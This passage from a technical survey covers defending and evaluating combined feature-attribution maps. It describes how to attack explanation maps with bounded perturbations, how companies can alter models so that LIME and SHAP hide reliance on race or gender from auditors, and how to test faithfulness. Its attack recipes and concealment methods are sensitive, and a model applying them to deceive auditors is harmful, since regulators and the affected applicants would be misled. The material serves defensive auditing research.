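A defender who wants to rely on a combination has to attack it directly. The search can again use Dombrowski and colleagues' objective, applied to the combined map, with a limit on how much the change δ may alter any value of the input x. This limit, the attacker's budget, must be the same for every method compared. Hahnemann and colleagues set it to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale in their tests of Grad-CAM. A fixed budget removes the main ambiguity in Rieger and Hansen's results, where each method's attack changed the images by a different amount.

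The first term of the objective measures only how far the mean is from the target, so the members can miss the target in opposite directions. If the target is (0.7, 0.3), members with the maps (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6) average out to it exactly, though neither is close to it. The attacker therefore has many ways to succeed, but gradient descent can get stuck where the members' gradients cancel. The defender should also run an attack on the worst member, which replaces the first term with

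max over j of ‖Eⱼ(x + δ) − Tⱼ‖²,

where Tⱼ is member j's own map of the target image. The mean can't be further from its target than the worst member is from its own, so success on every member guarantees success on the mean. He and colleagues used a maximum of this kind against their three detectors. After running both attacks, the defender keeps the altered image that moves the combined map closest to the target.

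Ranking and some perturbation methods have no useful gradient. Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard workaround, in which the attacker computes the output with the real component and the gradient with a smooth approximation of it. If a combination seems robust only because the attacker couldn't compute a gradient, the test hasn't measured its robustness.

Hahnemann and colleagues found that accuracy under attack settled quickly, but the map needed at least 200 steps before it stopped getting closer to the target. They used 500 steps in their final evaluation and retuned the attack for every defended network. The form of the loss mattered even more in their attacks on both the label and the map. When the loss rewarded any wrong label, growing confidence in that label outweighed the part of the loss for the map, and only 23% of attacks produced a convincing false map. When they targeted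 the most likely wrong label instead, 99% did. A defender who had tried only the first version would have badly overestimated the network's resistance.

Using several random starting points within the budget takes little extra work and guards against a search that gets stuck. Tramèr and colleagues attacked their last few images by starting from an image that already fooled the classifier and moving back toward the original. An attack on maps can likewise start from the target image, whose map is already right, and blend it toward the original while keeping its map close to the target's. This works best if the two images have the same predicted class.

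*Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) measures the distance to the target map before the attack starts and after it converges. Dividing the reduction in distance by the starting distance gives the share of the gap that the attacker closed. This share is comparable between peaked and flat maps, unlike the raw squared errors for AGG-Mean.

A success rate is easier to interpret, but it needs a threshold for what counts as success. Hahnemann and colleagues had seven people judge whether manipulated maps were close to the target, then chose the threshold that best reproduced the majority's judgments. The threshold was a mean squared error of 0.084 for a target shaped like a square and 0.141 for one that highlighted the right half of the image. A threshold set for one kind of target may be wrong for another.

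Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that tests with small perturbations measure the network's weakness as well as the attribution method's. They count inputs as similar only if the network's raw score for the predicted class is also similar, and average how much the map changes over those inputs. Their objection matters for comparing attribution methods in general, but a defender has a particular network to protect, so its weaknesses belong in the result. An average over similar inputs also gives little information about the worst one. The condition on the output is still worth adopting, because if an attack leaves the label at "dog" while confidence falls from 95% to 55%, part of the change in the map may be a correct response to the change in the output.

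**A range of budgets.** A result at one budget can make a defense look much better or worse than it is. Here is an example with invented success rates:

| Largest change per color value | Hardest single method | Combined map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 55% | 20% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% |
| 8 | 100% | 97% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% |

Combining the methods prevents almost two-thirds of the successful attacks at a budget of 2, but 3% at a budget of 8. Across the table, the attacker needs roughly twice the budget to do as well against the combined map as against the single method. This protection is useful if a change of 4 would be visible or if something else in the system limits the size of the change, but it is nearly useless if even a change of 8 is invisible.

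The curve also helps reveal a broken attack. The success rate should never fall as the budget grows. With an unlimited budget, it should reach 100% for targets with the same prediction, because the attacker could submit the target image itself. Tramèr and colleagues treated similar anomalies as signs of a faulty evaluation. The joint attack should also do at least as well as attacks on single members, so it needs more work if an image made to fool LRP alone moves the average further.

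The defender should compare the combination with other defenses as well as with its own members. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels, is a strong candidate. Hahnemann and colleagues tested three standard versions on a small network trained on CIFAR-10. None of their prediction-preserving attacks could then produce the square-shaped Grad-CAM map, even though the training did not take explanations into account. However, ordinary accuracy fell from about 92% to between 75% and 80%. Averaging maps leaves accuracy unchanged, so it may be the better choice where a loss of that size is unacceptable, even if it stops fewer attacks.

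## When the model itself has been altered

Rieger and Hansen's defense assumes that the attacker can't change the network. They note that when Heo and colleagues changed a network's weights, the attacks carried over to every attribution method considered. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues found in *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (2020) that one altered model made a sensitive feature look unimportant under six methods at once, including LIME and Integrated Gradients. Combining attribution methods from different families helps against input attacks, but it may not help when the model itself has been altered.

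An auditor who computes the maps independently doesn't escape this problem, because the deployed model is the altered one.

### An error that every member shares

Suppose a loan model relies mostly on the applicant's district and a little on income, so that the true map is (0.8, 0.2). The company alters the model. It still relies on the same features and makes the same decisions, but all three of the auditor's methods now give most of the credit to income:

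| Map (district, income) | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Member B | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Member C | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.0, 1.0) |
| Mean | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.9) |

On the original model, the members' average squared error is 0.013, and averaging their maps removes all of it because A's and B's errors cancel. On the altered model, the average squared error is 0.993, and the mean map still has a squared error of 0.980. Averaging removes only the members' spread around their mean, which is 0.013 in both cases. The other rules fail too, because the median of the altered maps is also (0.1, 0.9) and every member ranks income first.

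Once a model has been altered, it can give false attribution maps for one applicant after another with no further work from the attacker, whereas an outsider who manipulates inputs has to find a new, subtle change for each one.

### Multiplying LIME and SHAP

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tested a combination of attribution methods on altered models, using COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with scores for their risk of reoffending. The altered models decide real cases by race, but LIME and SHAP fail to detect this because both query the model on artificial inputs that often don't resemble real people.

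Their combination multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They rated the quality of the deception from 0 to 1. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45 and got worse gradually, while LIME held up until about 0.7 and failed quickly beyond 0.8. The product's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the deception reached about 0.75, and then declined more gently than LIME's.

This is a modest gain, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair yet. Each altered model was built to fool LIME or SHAP, and none was built to fool the product of their scores. Multiplying the scores also looks like a poor way to catch a hidden feature. If race scores 0.4 under SHAP and 0 under LIME, the product is 0, so hiding race from one method also hides it from the combined score, whereas a plain average would be 0.2.

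### Combining abductive explanations

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) had more success with a different kind of explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the model's decision, whatever values the other features take. The set must also be minimal, so that removing any one feature would break the guarantee.

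In one of their examples, a model approves a loan if any of these rules applies:

- The applicant is under 20 and borrowing for education.
- The applicant is over 30, borrowing for real estate and has a credit score above 700.
- The credit score is above 700 and the bank balance above 300,000.
- The applicant is over 25 and the bank balance is above 1,000,000.

The model refuses a 22-year-old who wants to buy real estate and has a credit score of 0 and a balance of 50,000. Age and credit score together are enough to guarantee the refusal, because the age prevents the first, second and fourth rules from applying and the credit score prevents the third. Age and balance are also enough, as are balance, credit score and purpose together.

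A single explanation would leave out features that matter, and a full list can be too long to read. Biradar and colleagues therefore turn the list into one score per feature, in three ways:

| Index | How it scores a feature | Age | Credit score | Balance | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel | Number of explanations that contain it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | The same, but each explanation counts as 1 ÷ its size | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
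| Responsibility | 1 ÷ size of the smallest explanation that contains it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

These scores don't fit easily into AGG-Mean, which needs maps that sum to one. Suppose a feature's score depends only on the explanations that contain it. If features 1 and 2 form the only explanation, each gets ½. If features 3 and 4 form a second explanation, they also get ½ each, and the total is 2. Rescaling the total to one would halve the scores of features 1 and 2, even though the explanation that contains them hasn't changed.

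Biradar and colleagues tested the indices on altered models that decide most real cases by race alone. The models for COMPAS also contain two decoy features unrelated to race, which LIME and SHAP tend to identify as important instead. The table shows how often race and the first decoy ranked first, averaged over ten runs. Features can tie for first place, so the two figures can add up to more than 100%.

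| Method | Fooling LIME: race first | Fooling LIME: decoy first | Fooling SHAP: race first | Fooling SHAP: decoy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0% | 49% | – | – |
| SHAP | – | – | 24% | 29% |
| Responsibility | 91% | 59% | 93% | 67% |
| Holler–Packel | 83% | 17% | 84% | 17% |
| Deegan–Packel | 83% | 17% | 84% | 17% |

The responsibility index ranks race first most often, but in at least half the cases it ties race with the decoy. The other two indices separate them much better. When those two don't rank race first, they may not be wrong, since Biradar and colleagues report that this happened only in cases that the altered model had decided without using race. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, gender never came first under LIME or SHAP, but came first in at least 87% of cases under all three indices.

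The result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about averaging different attribution methods. Biradar and colleagues combine explanations of one kind, each already exact for the model. The protection comes from that exactness, because an abductive explanation holds for every possible value of the features it leaves out, while LIME and SHAP rely on a sample of queries. Combining the explanations makes them easier to read.

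Exact indices also require access to the model's internal structure and a lot of computation. For most common types of model, finding even one abductive explanation is intractable in general, and calculating the indices requires finding all of them. This seems infeasible for an image network with 150,528 inputs.

### Scoring explanations on real data

An auditor can also take an explanation from any source and check it against the model's decisions on real people. AXE, a measure from Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, does this in three steps:

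1. For each person, take the feature or features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Using only those features, find the most similar people in the dataset and look up the model's decisions about them.
3. Predict the person's own decision from these neighbors. The score is the share of people for whom the prediction is right.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with data in four clusters, centered at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs yes whenever the first feature is positive. For a person at (2, 2), if the explanation names the first feature, the neighbors come from the two clusters where that feature is about 2. The model outputs yes for nearly all of them, so the explanation scores about 1. If the explanation names the second feature, half the neighbors come from the cluster at (−2, 2), where the model outputs no, so the explanation scores about 0.5.

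A more common test changes the supposedly important features and measures how much the output changes. In this example, a small change to the first feature doesn't take the person across zero, so the output stays the same and both explanations score zero. A large change does take the person across zero, but it often produces a point unlike any in the data. An altered model can behave differently on such points, so these tests share a weakness with LIME and SHAP.

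Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with two of these tests on ten altered models, using COMPAS, German Credit and a dataset on crime in US communities. They wrote the explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature the model used and others naming a decoy. AXE always scored the correct explanations higher, giving them 0.955 to 1.000 and the misleading ones 0.680 to 0.765. The two sensitivity tests failed to do so in half of their 20 comparisons. In one case on German Credit, one of them gave the misleading explanation 0.148 and the correct one 0.032.

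Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) report the same scores in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* and add a reason to trust this approach. The original and altered models decide real cases the same way, so a good explanation of those cases should be the same for both. AXE meets this condition because it never queries the model on an invented person.

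AXE needs only the order of the features, so an auditor could apply it to a combined map, though neither paper does. Two cautions apply:

- **A high score can be empty.** If a model approves 70% of applicants, a useless feature can still score about 0.7, because most neighbors of any applicant were approved. The auditor should compare the map's top feature with the protected feature and with a few irrelevant ones.
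- **AXE measures prediction, not use.** If the example had only the clusters at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), both features would predict every decision and both explanations would score 1. A postcode that closely tracks ethnicity would cause the same problem.

### What an auditor can do

The auditor should establish who trained the model and whether anyone can still change its weights. If the company under audit trained it, the auditor can't use attributions to clear the company, however many methods they combine. The auditor can keep a copy of the weights and later check that the deployed file is identical. A match shows that nobody has changed the model since the audit, though the company may have altered it before then.

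Access to the model's internals also helps expose false answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated developers who answer a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing at detecting this, even with many more queries. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and access to its hidden layers added about another 0.11. These figures are only a rough guide, because the models were small classifiers with five inputs and swapping an answer differs from altering a model.

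The auditor can also include members that query the model only on realistic data. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, list several variants of LIME and SHAP that come closer to this. For example, Neighborhood SHAP compares a person with similar real people, while CLIME restricts LIME's artificial inputs with rules that an expert must write by hand. Their own defense keeps LIME and SHAP but compares each answer the model gives them with the labels of the most similar real records, which the auditor collects independently. If the model's answers to the explainer's queries look more abnormal than its answers on real records, the model has probably been altered to hide features it uses. In their tests, this defense detected the concealment and recovered the hidden features using only the model's final decisions.

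A realistic member does little good if the auditor averages it with fooled members. Suppose it gives the true map (0.8, 0.2) while two others give (0.1, 0.9) and (0.0, 1.0). The mean is (0.3, 0.7), which still puts income first, so the auditor should report the realistic member separately. Realistic queries aren't always enough. The plain gradient is computed at the real person's own record, yet it was one of the six methods that Dimanov and colleagues found to be fooled.

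The most reliable check for discrimination is therefore to compare outcomes across groups. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that after-the-fact explanations can't certify a model's fairness, and they set out the standard outcome tests. Statistical parity requires the same approval rate in each group. Equalized odds requires each group to have the same approval rate among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default. Equalized odds is harder to test on loans because the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

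Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another. With 100 real applicants from each group, the standard error of the 20-point gap is about 7 points. With 1,000 from each, it falls to about 2. The auditor needs only the model's decisions for this, not its weights. Goyal and colleagues find that more queries improve estimates of such gaps far more than access to the model's internals does.

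An outcome test can also find unfairness that an accurate attribution map would not show. Dimanov and colleagues describe a model that ignores age but rejects the only deserving young applicant and approves both deserving older ones. Age correctly receives an attribution of zero, yet the approval rate among deserving applicants is 0% for the young and 100% for the old. The example has only five people, too few to prove anything about a real lender, but the same pattern can occur in a large population when other features act as proxies for age.

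A gap between groups doesn't show which feature caused it, so the auditor may still need attributions to investigate. A model can also pass these tests while judging the groups by different criteria. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company can manipulate the audit dataset to make its model appear fair. The auditor should therefore draw the sample of decisions from the company's operating records instead of accepting a file prepared for the audit.

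## Checking whether the combined map is faithful

A combined map can withstand an attack and still misrepresent the model. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that the most stable map is a constant one, which gives the same scores for every input and explains nothing. Rieger and Hansen's attack tests measured only how much AGG-Mean's map changed, not whether it was faithful to the network before the attack.

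Researchers have no correct map for a trained network to compare against, so they test faithfulness indirectly. They change the input and check whether the map's scores predict the effect on the output, or they change the network and check whether the map changes too.

### Changing the input

Rieger and Hansen divided each image into about 300 segments that follow its visible outlines. They replaced the highest-scoring segment with uninformative filler, then the next, and recorded the network's output each time. If the map gives its highest scores to the regions the network relies on, the output falls early. For example, if the output drops by 80 points at the first of four removals and stays there, the average drop is 80, but if it drops only at the last removal, the average is 20.

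This test uses only the order of the segments. Sensitivity-n also uses the size of the scores. It removes many random sets of n pixels and computes the correlation between each set's total score and the fall in output. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, replaces the correlation with a squared error:

average of (I · φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²,

where φ is the map and I is the change subtracted from the input.

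Take the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), with removal setting a feature to zero. The last map in this table is the correct map scaled to sum to one:

| Removed | Fall in output | Predicted by (3, 1) | Predicted by (2, 2) | Predicted by (0.75, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **Infidelity** | | 0 | 0.67 | 4.88 |
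| **Correlation** | | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |

Scaling gives the correct map a far worse infidelity score than the wrong map but doesn't affect the correlation. Anyone who tests AGG-Mean should therefore use a correlation, or fit a single scale factor to the map before computing infidelity.

All these tests share the weakness that the output may fall just because an image with blocks of filler looks unlike anything in the training data. A test called ROAR avoids this by retraining the network on images with the pixels removed, but this takes a lot of computation and means testing a different network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation both did worse than random scores on ROAR, although only Guided Backpropagation has the defect described below.

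### How combined maps score

The best evidence for averaging comes from Rieger and Hansen's region-removal test, where higher is better:

| Network | Best single method | Its score | AGG-Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Grad-CAM | 78.7 | 79.9 |
| ResNet101 | Grad-CAM | 77.8 | 81.1 |
| ResNet50 | Guided Backpropagation | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Xception | SmoothGrad | 75.0 | 76.7 |

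AGG-Mean matched or beat every individual method on all five networks. The best individual method varied by network, so a defender who had chosen one in advance would often have done worse. On two datasets of small grayscale images, Rieger and Hansen used Sensitivity-n instead and found that AGG-Mean performed about as well as the best individual methods. They suggest that methods disagree less on easy tasks, which leaves less for averaging to correct.

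However, the AGG-Mean in this table averages the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, not the three methods in the combination they attacked. They don't appear to have tested that combination for faithfulness, so the evidence that averaging is accurate and the evidence that it resists attacks come from different combinations.

Decker and colleagues got a less favorable result for the plain mean. They combined seven methods and measured infidelity, where lower is better:

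| Network | Best single method | Its infidelity | Plain mean | Weights optimized for infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | SmoothGrad | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | SmoothGrad | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | Grad-CAM | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | Grad-CAM | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | SmoothGrad | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain mean always scored worse than the best member, though better than at least five of the seven. It also scored worse than the best member on four other datasets, three of them medical. This is expected, because the error decomposition guarantees an improvement only over the average member. Optimized weights beat the best member on every network and took about 0.8 to 1.5 seconds per image to find. Most of the benefit came from the first few methods. On ResNet18, going from two methods to three lowered infidelity from 2.69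 to 2.46, and adding four more lowered it only to 2.43.

A second test on ResNet18 gave a different ranking. Decker and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels and averaged the fall in the class score over removals of 10% to 90% of the image. The fall was 9.57 for the plain mean and 9.50 for the weights optimized for infidelity, so the weights chosen for faithfulness did slightly worse than equal weights. Guided Backpropagation alone reached 9.77, and weights optimized for stability produced the largest fall, 10.37. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses such conflicts. Under its definition of infidelity, the result depends on which distribution of changes the tester specifies, which is one source of disagreement. A combination may therefore score best on one faithfulness test only because it suits that test.

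Agreement with people is a poor substitute for these tests. When Rieger and Hansen compared attribution maps with regions that people had marked, AGG-Mean only tied with SmoothGrad on ResNet101. On ResNet50, AGG-Mean had a similarity of 0.66 and Guided Backpropagation only 0.49, although the two tied in the region-removal test on that network.

### Members that barely depend on the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working backward, and compared each new map with the original. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as that learning disappears. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without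 using a network.

Whether a map passes can depend on whether the defender keeps the signs of the scores or takes absolute values. Yeh and colleagues randomized only the last layer of a ResNet-50 and computed the rank correlation between the old and new maps. For the plain gradient, the correlation was 0.17 with signs and 0.57 with absolute values; for Integrated Gradients, it was 0.18 and 0.61. Random weights scramble the signs, but the image still influences where the large scores fall. A combination built from absolute values may therefore look almost unchanged even when the network can no longer classify.

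Sixt and colleagues found that most versions of LRP share the problem, and they explain why. The common z⁺ rule passes scores backward in proportion to positive contributions only, so each layer mixes the scores without any cancellation. Suppose every layer has two units. The rule sends 70% of the first unit's score to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and it splits the second unit's score 40% to 60%. An explanation for "cat" starts with all the score on the first unit, and one for "dog" with all of it on the second:

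| Layers passed | Scores for "cat" | Scores for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, the map hardly depends on which class it is supposed to explain. When Sixt and colleagues gave VGG16 a picture of a cat and a dog, the LRP maps for the two animals were practically identical. DeepLIFT passed their tests because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other during the backward pass.

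Rieger and Hansen relied heavily on code from Dombrowski and colleagues, who used LRP's z⁺ rule for every layer except the first. Two of the three methods in the attacked AGG-Mean combination, LRP and Guided Backpropagation, therefore probably respond weakly to the network's later layers. For a rough estimate, suppose the three methods' maps have equal variance and are uncorrelated. If randomizing the later layers leaves two maps unchanged and replaces the third with an unrelated one, the old and new averages still have a correlation of 0.67.

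The direct attacks suggest that AGG-Mean's resistance doesn't come from the members that mostly reflect the image. Guided Backpropagation and LRP were both easier to push toward a target map than the plain gradient, which does depend on the weights. Both methods still respond to the early layers and to the image, which the attacker controls. Insensitive members do make the combined map less useful, because even a well-preserved map is of little use to a doctor if most of it would look the same for a different diagnosis.

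The case against these methods isn't settled. Sixt and colleagues found that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code kept Guided Backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers changed, so the original result was somewhat exaggerated. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the randomization test, and describes tasks where Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient do equally well. Sixt and colleagues also accept that insensitivity to later layers may do little harm in some applications, such as predicting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans when small local features are enough.

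### Averaging answers to different questions

A member can be faithful and still not belong in the average. Yeh and colleagues proved that several methods minimize infidelity, each for its own kind of change to the input:

| Method | Change whose effect it predicts best |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | A tiny change to one feature |
| Occlusion | Removal of one feature |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Replacement of the whole input by the baseline |
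| Shapley values | Removal of random sets of features, with certain set sizes more likely |

In the earlier example of an applicant whose income is far above the model's limit, the gradient was 0 and the Integrated Gradients score was 1. Both are right, because changing the income slightly would not affect the output, while reducing it to zero would lower the output by 1. Their average, 0.5, matches neither effect.

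The mismatch may be worse for Guided Backpropagation and similar methods. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that their maps show the input information the network used, instead of scoring the inputs. If so, averaging one with a gradient map mixes different kinds of quantities, and scaling both to sum to one hides the difference.

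Rieger and Hansen correctly cite Yeh and colleagues as having shown that a combination of two popular methods is optimal for fidelity. That combination computes Integrated Gradients for many random changes to the input and averages the results in a way that resembles SmoothGrad, with weights that depend on the changes. The result supports running one method inside another, but it provides little evidence about AGG-Mean, which averages finished maps.

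A more direct test uses a model that is known to rely on particular features. Yeh and colleagues made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one network that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people guessed from attribution maps which half the network had used. They were right 47% of the time with the plain gradient, 50% with SmoothGrad and 53% with Integrated Gradients, all close to chance. With a map optimized to predict the effect of removing either half, they were right 88% of the time. The study is small, and the optimized map was designed for this question. A defender could run the same test on a combined map, and it would be hard to trust a combination that failed.

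### When smoothing costs faithfulness

Moderate smoothing can make a map more faithful, although heavy smoothing can make it less so. On handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad lowered the plain gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 and its largest change under small random perturbations from 0.86 to 0.23. On ImageNet, this sensitivity fell by about half, while infidelity barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.24.

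Their explanation is a bound on the smoothed map's infidelity, which is at most

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the maps that go into it. C₁ is small if the model's behavior varies much less between neighboring inputs than the maps' predictions do. C₂ is below one if the neighboring maps err in different directions. If C₁ is 0.01, for example, the denominator is 0.8, and the bound guarantees an improvement only if C₂ is below 0.8. At C₁ = 0.25 the denominator reaches zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Smoothing therefore helps most when the map is much more erratic than the model.

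Whether smoothing costs anything also depends on the size of the changes the reader cares about. In the earlier max(x₁, x₂) example, the plain gradient at (1.5, 1.0) is (1, 0), and SmoothGrad with a noise level of 1 gives (0.64, 0.36):

| Change | Actual fall in output | Plain gradient predicts | SmoothGrad predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower x₁ by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.064 |
| Lower x₂ by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.036 |
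| Lower x₁ by 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Lower x₂ by 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

The plain gradient is exactly right for the small changes. For the large ones, its average squared error is 0.125, compared with 0.075 for SmoothGrad. The smoothed map describes the model less accurately at this point but more accurately in the area around it.

Choosing weights for stability can also make the combined map less faithful. On Decker and colleagues' three convolutional networks, the weights optimized for stability gave slightly higher infidelity than the plain mean, but on the two transformers they gave lower infidelity.

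If Ghorbani and colleagues are right that a manipulated gradient map is correct for the manipulated image, a combined map that stays the same under attack has become less faithful to that image, at least when faithfulness is tested with small changes to it. The defender may still prefer the combined map, because the reader wants to know how the network treats images like this one, not how it behaves at a point the attacker picked. This is a reason to test faithfulness with changes large enough to move the image away from that point.

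### Whether an impossibility theorem covers averages

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved limits on what anyone can infer from certain maps. Unless users make strong assumptions about the data or the training, they can't conclude that a map lets them predict the model's response to a changed input better than random guessing would. The theorem applies to methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

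- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output minus the output for the baseline, or the average output if there are several baselines.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The difficulty arises even in models with one feature. The models x and 3x − 2x² both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so every complete method with a baseline of 0 gives the feature a score of 1 at x = 1 for both. But raising x slightly above 1 increases the output of the first model and lowers that of the second. If x is income, an applicant can't tell from the score whether earning more would help.

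A weighted average with fixed weights doesn't escape. Suppose the members are complete with the same baseline, and the weights wⱼ sum to one. If D is the difference between the two outputs, each member's scores add up to D, so the average's scores add up to

w₁D + … + w_JD = D.

The average is complete. It is also linear, because each member's score for a feature depends only on that feature's function, so any fixed mixture of those scores does too. The theorem therefore applies to an average of SHAP and Integrated Gradients just as it applies to either method alone. In the example, every member gives a score of 1, so their average is also 1.

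AGG-Mean's sum-to-one scaling breaks both properties. Its scores add to one whatever D is. If two features contribute 3 and 1, the scaled scores are 0.75 and 0.25. If the second feature's function doubles, they become 0.6 and 0.4, so the first feature's score falls although its own function hasn't changed.

This scaling often doesn't avoid the limit. If the members are complete with the same baseline, they all have the same total, and AGG-Mean is their plain average divided by D. A reader can infer nothing from the scaled map that they couldn't infer from the unscaled one, so the limit still holds. The argument fails if the members' totals differ or if the defender divides by sums of absolute values. It also fails for the combination that Rieger and Hansen attacked, since neither the plain gradient nor Guided Backpropagation is complete. The theorem doesn't establish whether the limit applies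 to such combinations. A member that isn't complete can supply missing information. In the example, the plain gradient is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second, but scaling each map to sum to one turns both gradients into 1 and removes that information.

Another drawback of restricting the ensemble to methods with good formal properties is that the averaged maps have little diversity. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods that satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar maps.

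*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof about a different kind of stability, which is whether a feature ranking stays the same from one model to another. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, and two equally good models each rely on a different one. No ranking can put one feature ahead of the other, be faithful to both models, and stay the same for both. An ensemble can gain stability by giving up some faithfulness to the individual models, but that trade is harder to make for an auditor who has to explain one particular model's decision.

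### A checking procedure

These steps put the tests above in an order that a defender can follow.

1. **Decide which changes the map should predict.** For a loan applicant, these might be realistic changes to income or debt. For a scan, they might be the removal of whole regions. Leave out members that answer a different question, or report them separately.

2. **Score each member and the combination.** Use a few hundred inputs and at least two tests, such as region removal and the correlation between scores and changes in output. For tabular data, AXE can be one of them. Include a random map and, for images, an edge detector as controls. Compare the combination with its best member, because beating the average member is a much lower bar.

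3. **Drop one member at a time and score the rest again.** If the score rises without a member, that member is making the combination less faithful.

4. **Randomize the last few layers and recompute every map.** Keep the signs if the methods provide them. Then use the damaged network's combined map in the region-removal test on the original network. If it scores nearly as well as the real map, most of the score comes from the image.

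5. **Repeat the second step on images altered by a joint attack.** This shows whether the map still describes the network when someone is trying to mislead the reader.

Here is an example of steps 2 to 4 with invented numbers. The last column gives the correlation between each map and its replacement after randomization:

| Map | Region removal | Correlation with output changes | Correlation after randomization |
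|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 72 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Plain gradient | 75 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 80 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 78 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| All three methods | 81 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Without plain gradient | 81 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Without Guided Backpropagation | 79 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Without Grad-CAM | 79 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Guided Backpropagation adds two points to the region-removal score, but the other columns suggest dropping it. Without it, the correlation with output changes is slightly higher and the map depends much more on what the network has learned. The plain gradient adds nothing to either faithfulness score, but it makes the map depend more on the weights and may make a joint attack harder. A defender would probably choose the plain gradient with Grad-CAM, and would then need to run the attack on that pair, because a result for the three-method combination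 doesn't carry over to it.

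## Using disagreement between methods as a warning

Averaging attribution maps hides how much they disagree. If three maps give postcode 0.8, 0.1 and 0.0 of their total attribution, the mean is 0.3, the same as if all three had given it 0.3. The disagreement may arise because one method picked up something the others missed, or because an attacker manipulated its map. AGG-Var lowers scores where the maps disagree, but the reader still can't see the disagreement. A defender can instead keep every map, measure the spread between them, and flag inputs where it is unusually large.

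A convenient measure of disagreement is the spread from the error decomposition, the average squared distance of the maps from their mean. The defender computes the spread for a few thousand clean inputs and sets the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile. The table uses the earlier example with members A, B and C, where feature 1 should come first. In the last row, the attacker also changes C, to (0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1).

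| Maps | Top feature under AGG-Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.018 |
| A changed | 2 | 0.084 |
| A and B changed | 2 | 0.078 |
| A, B and C changed | 2 | 0.011 |

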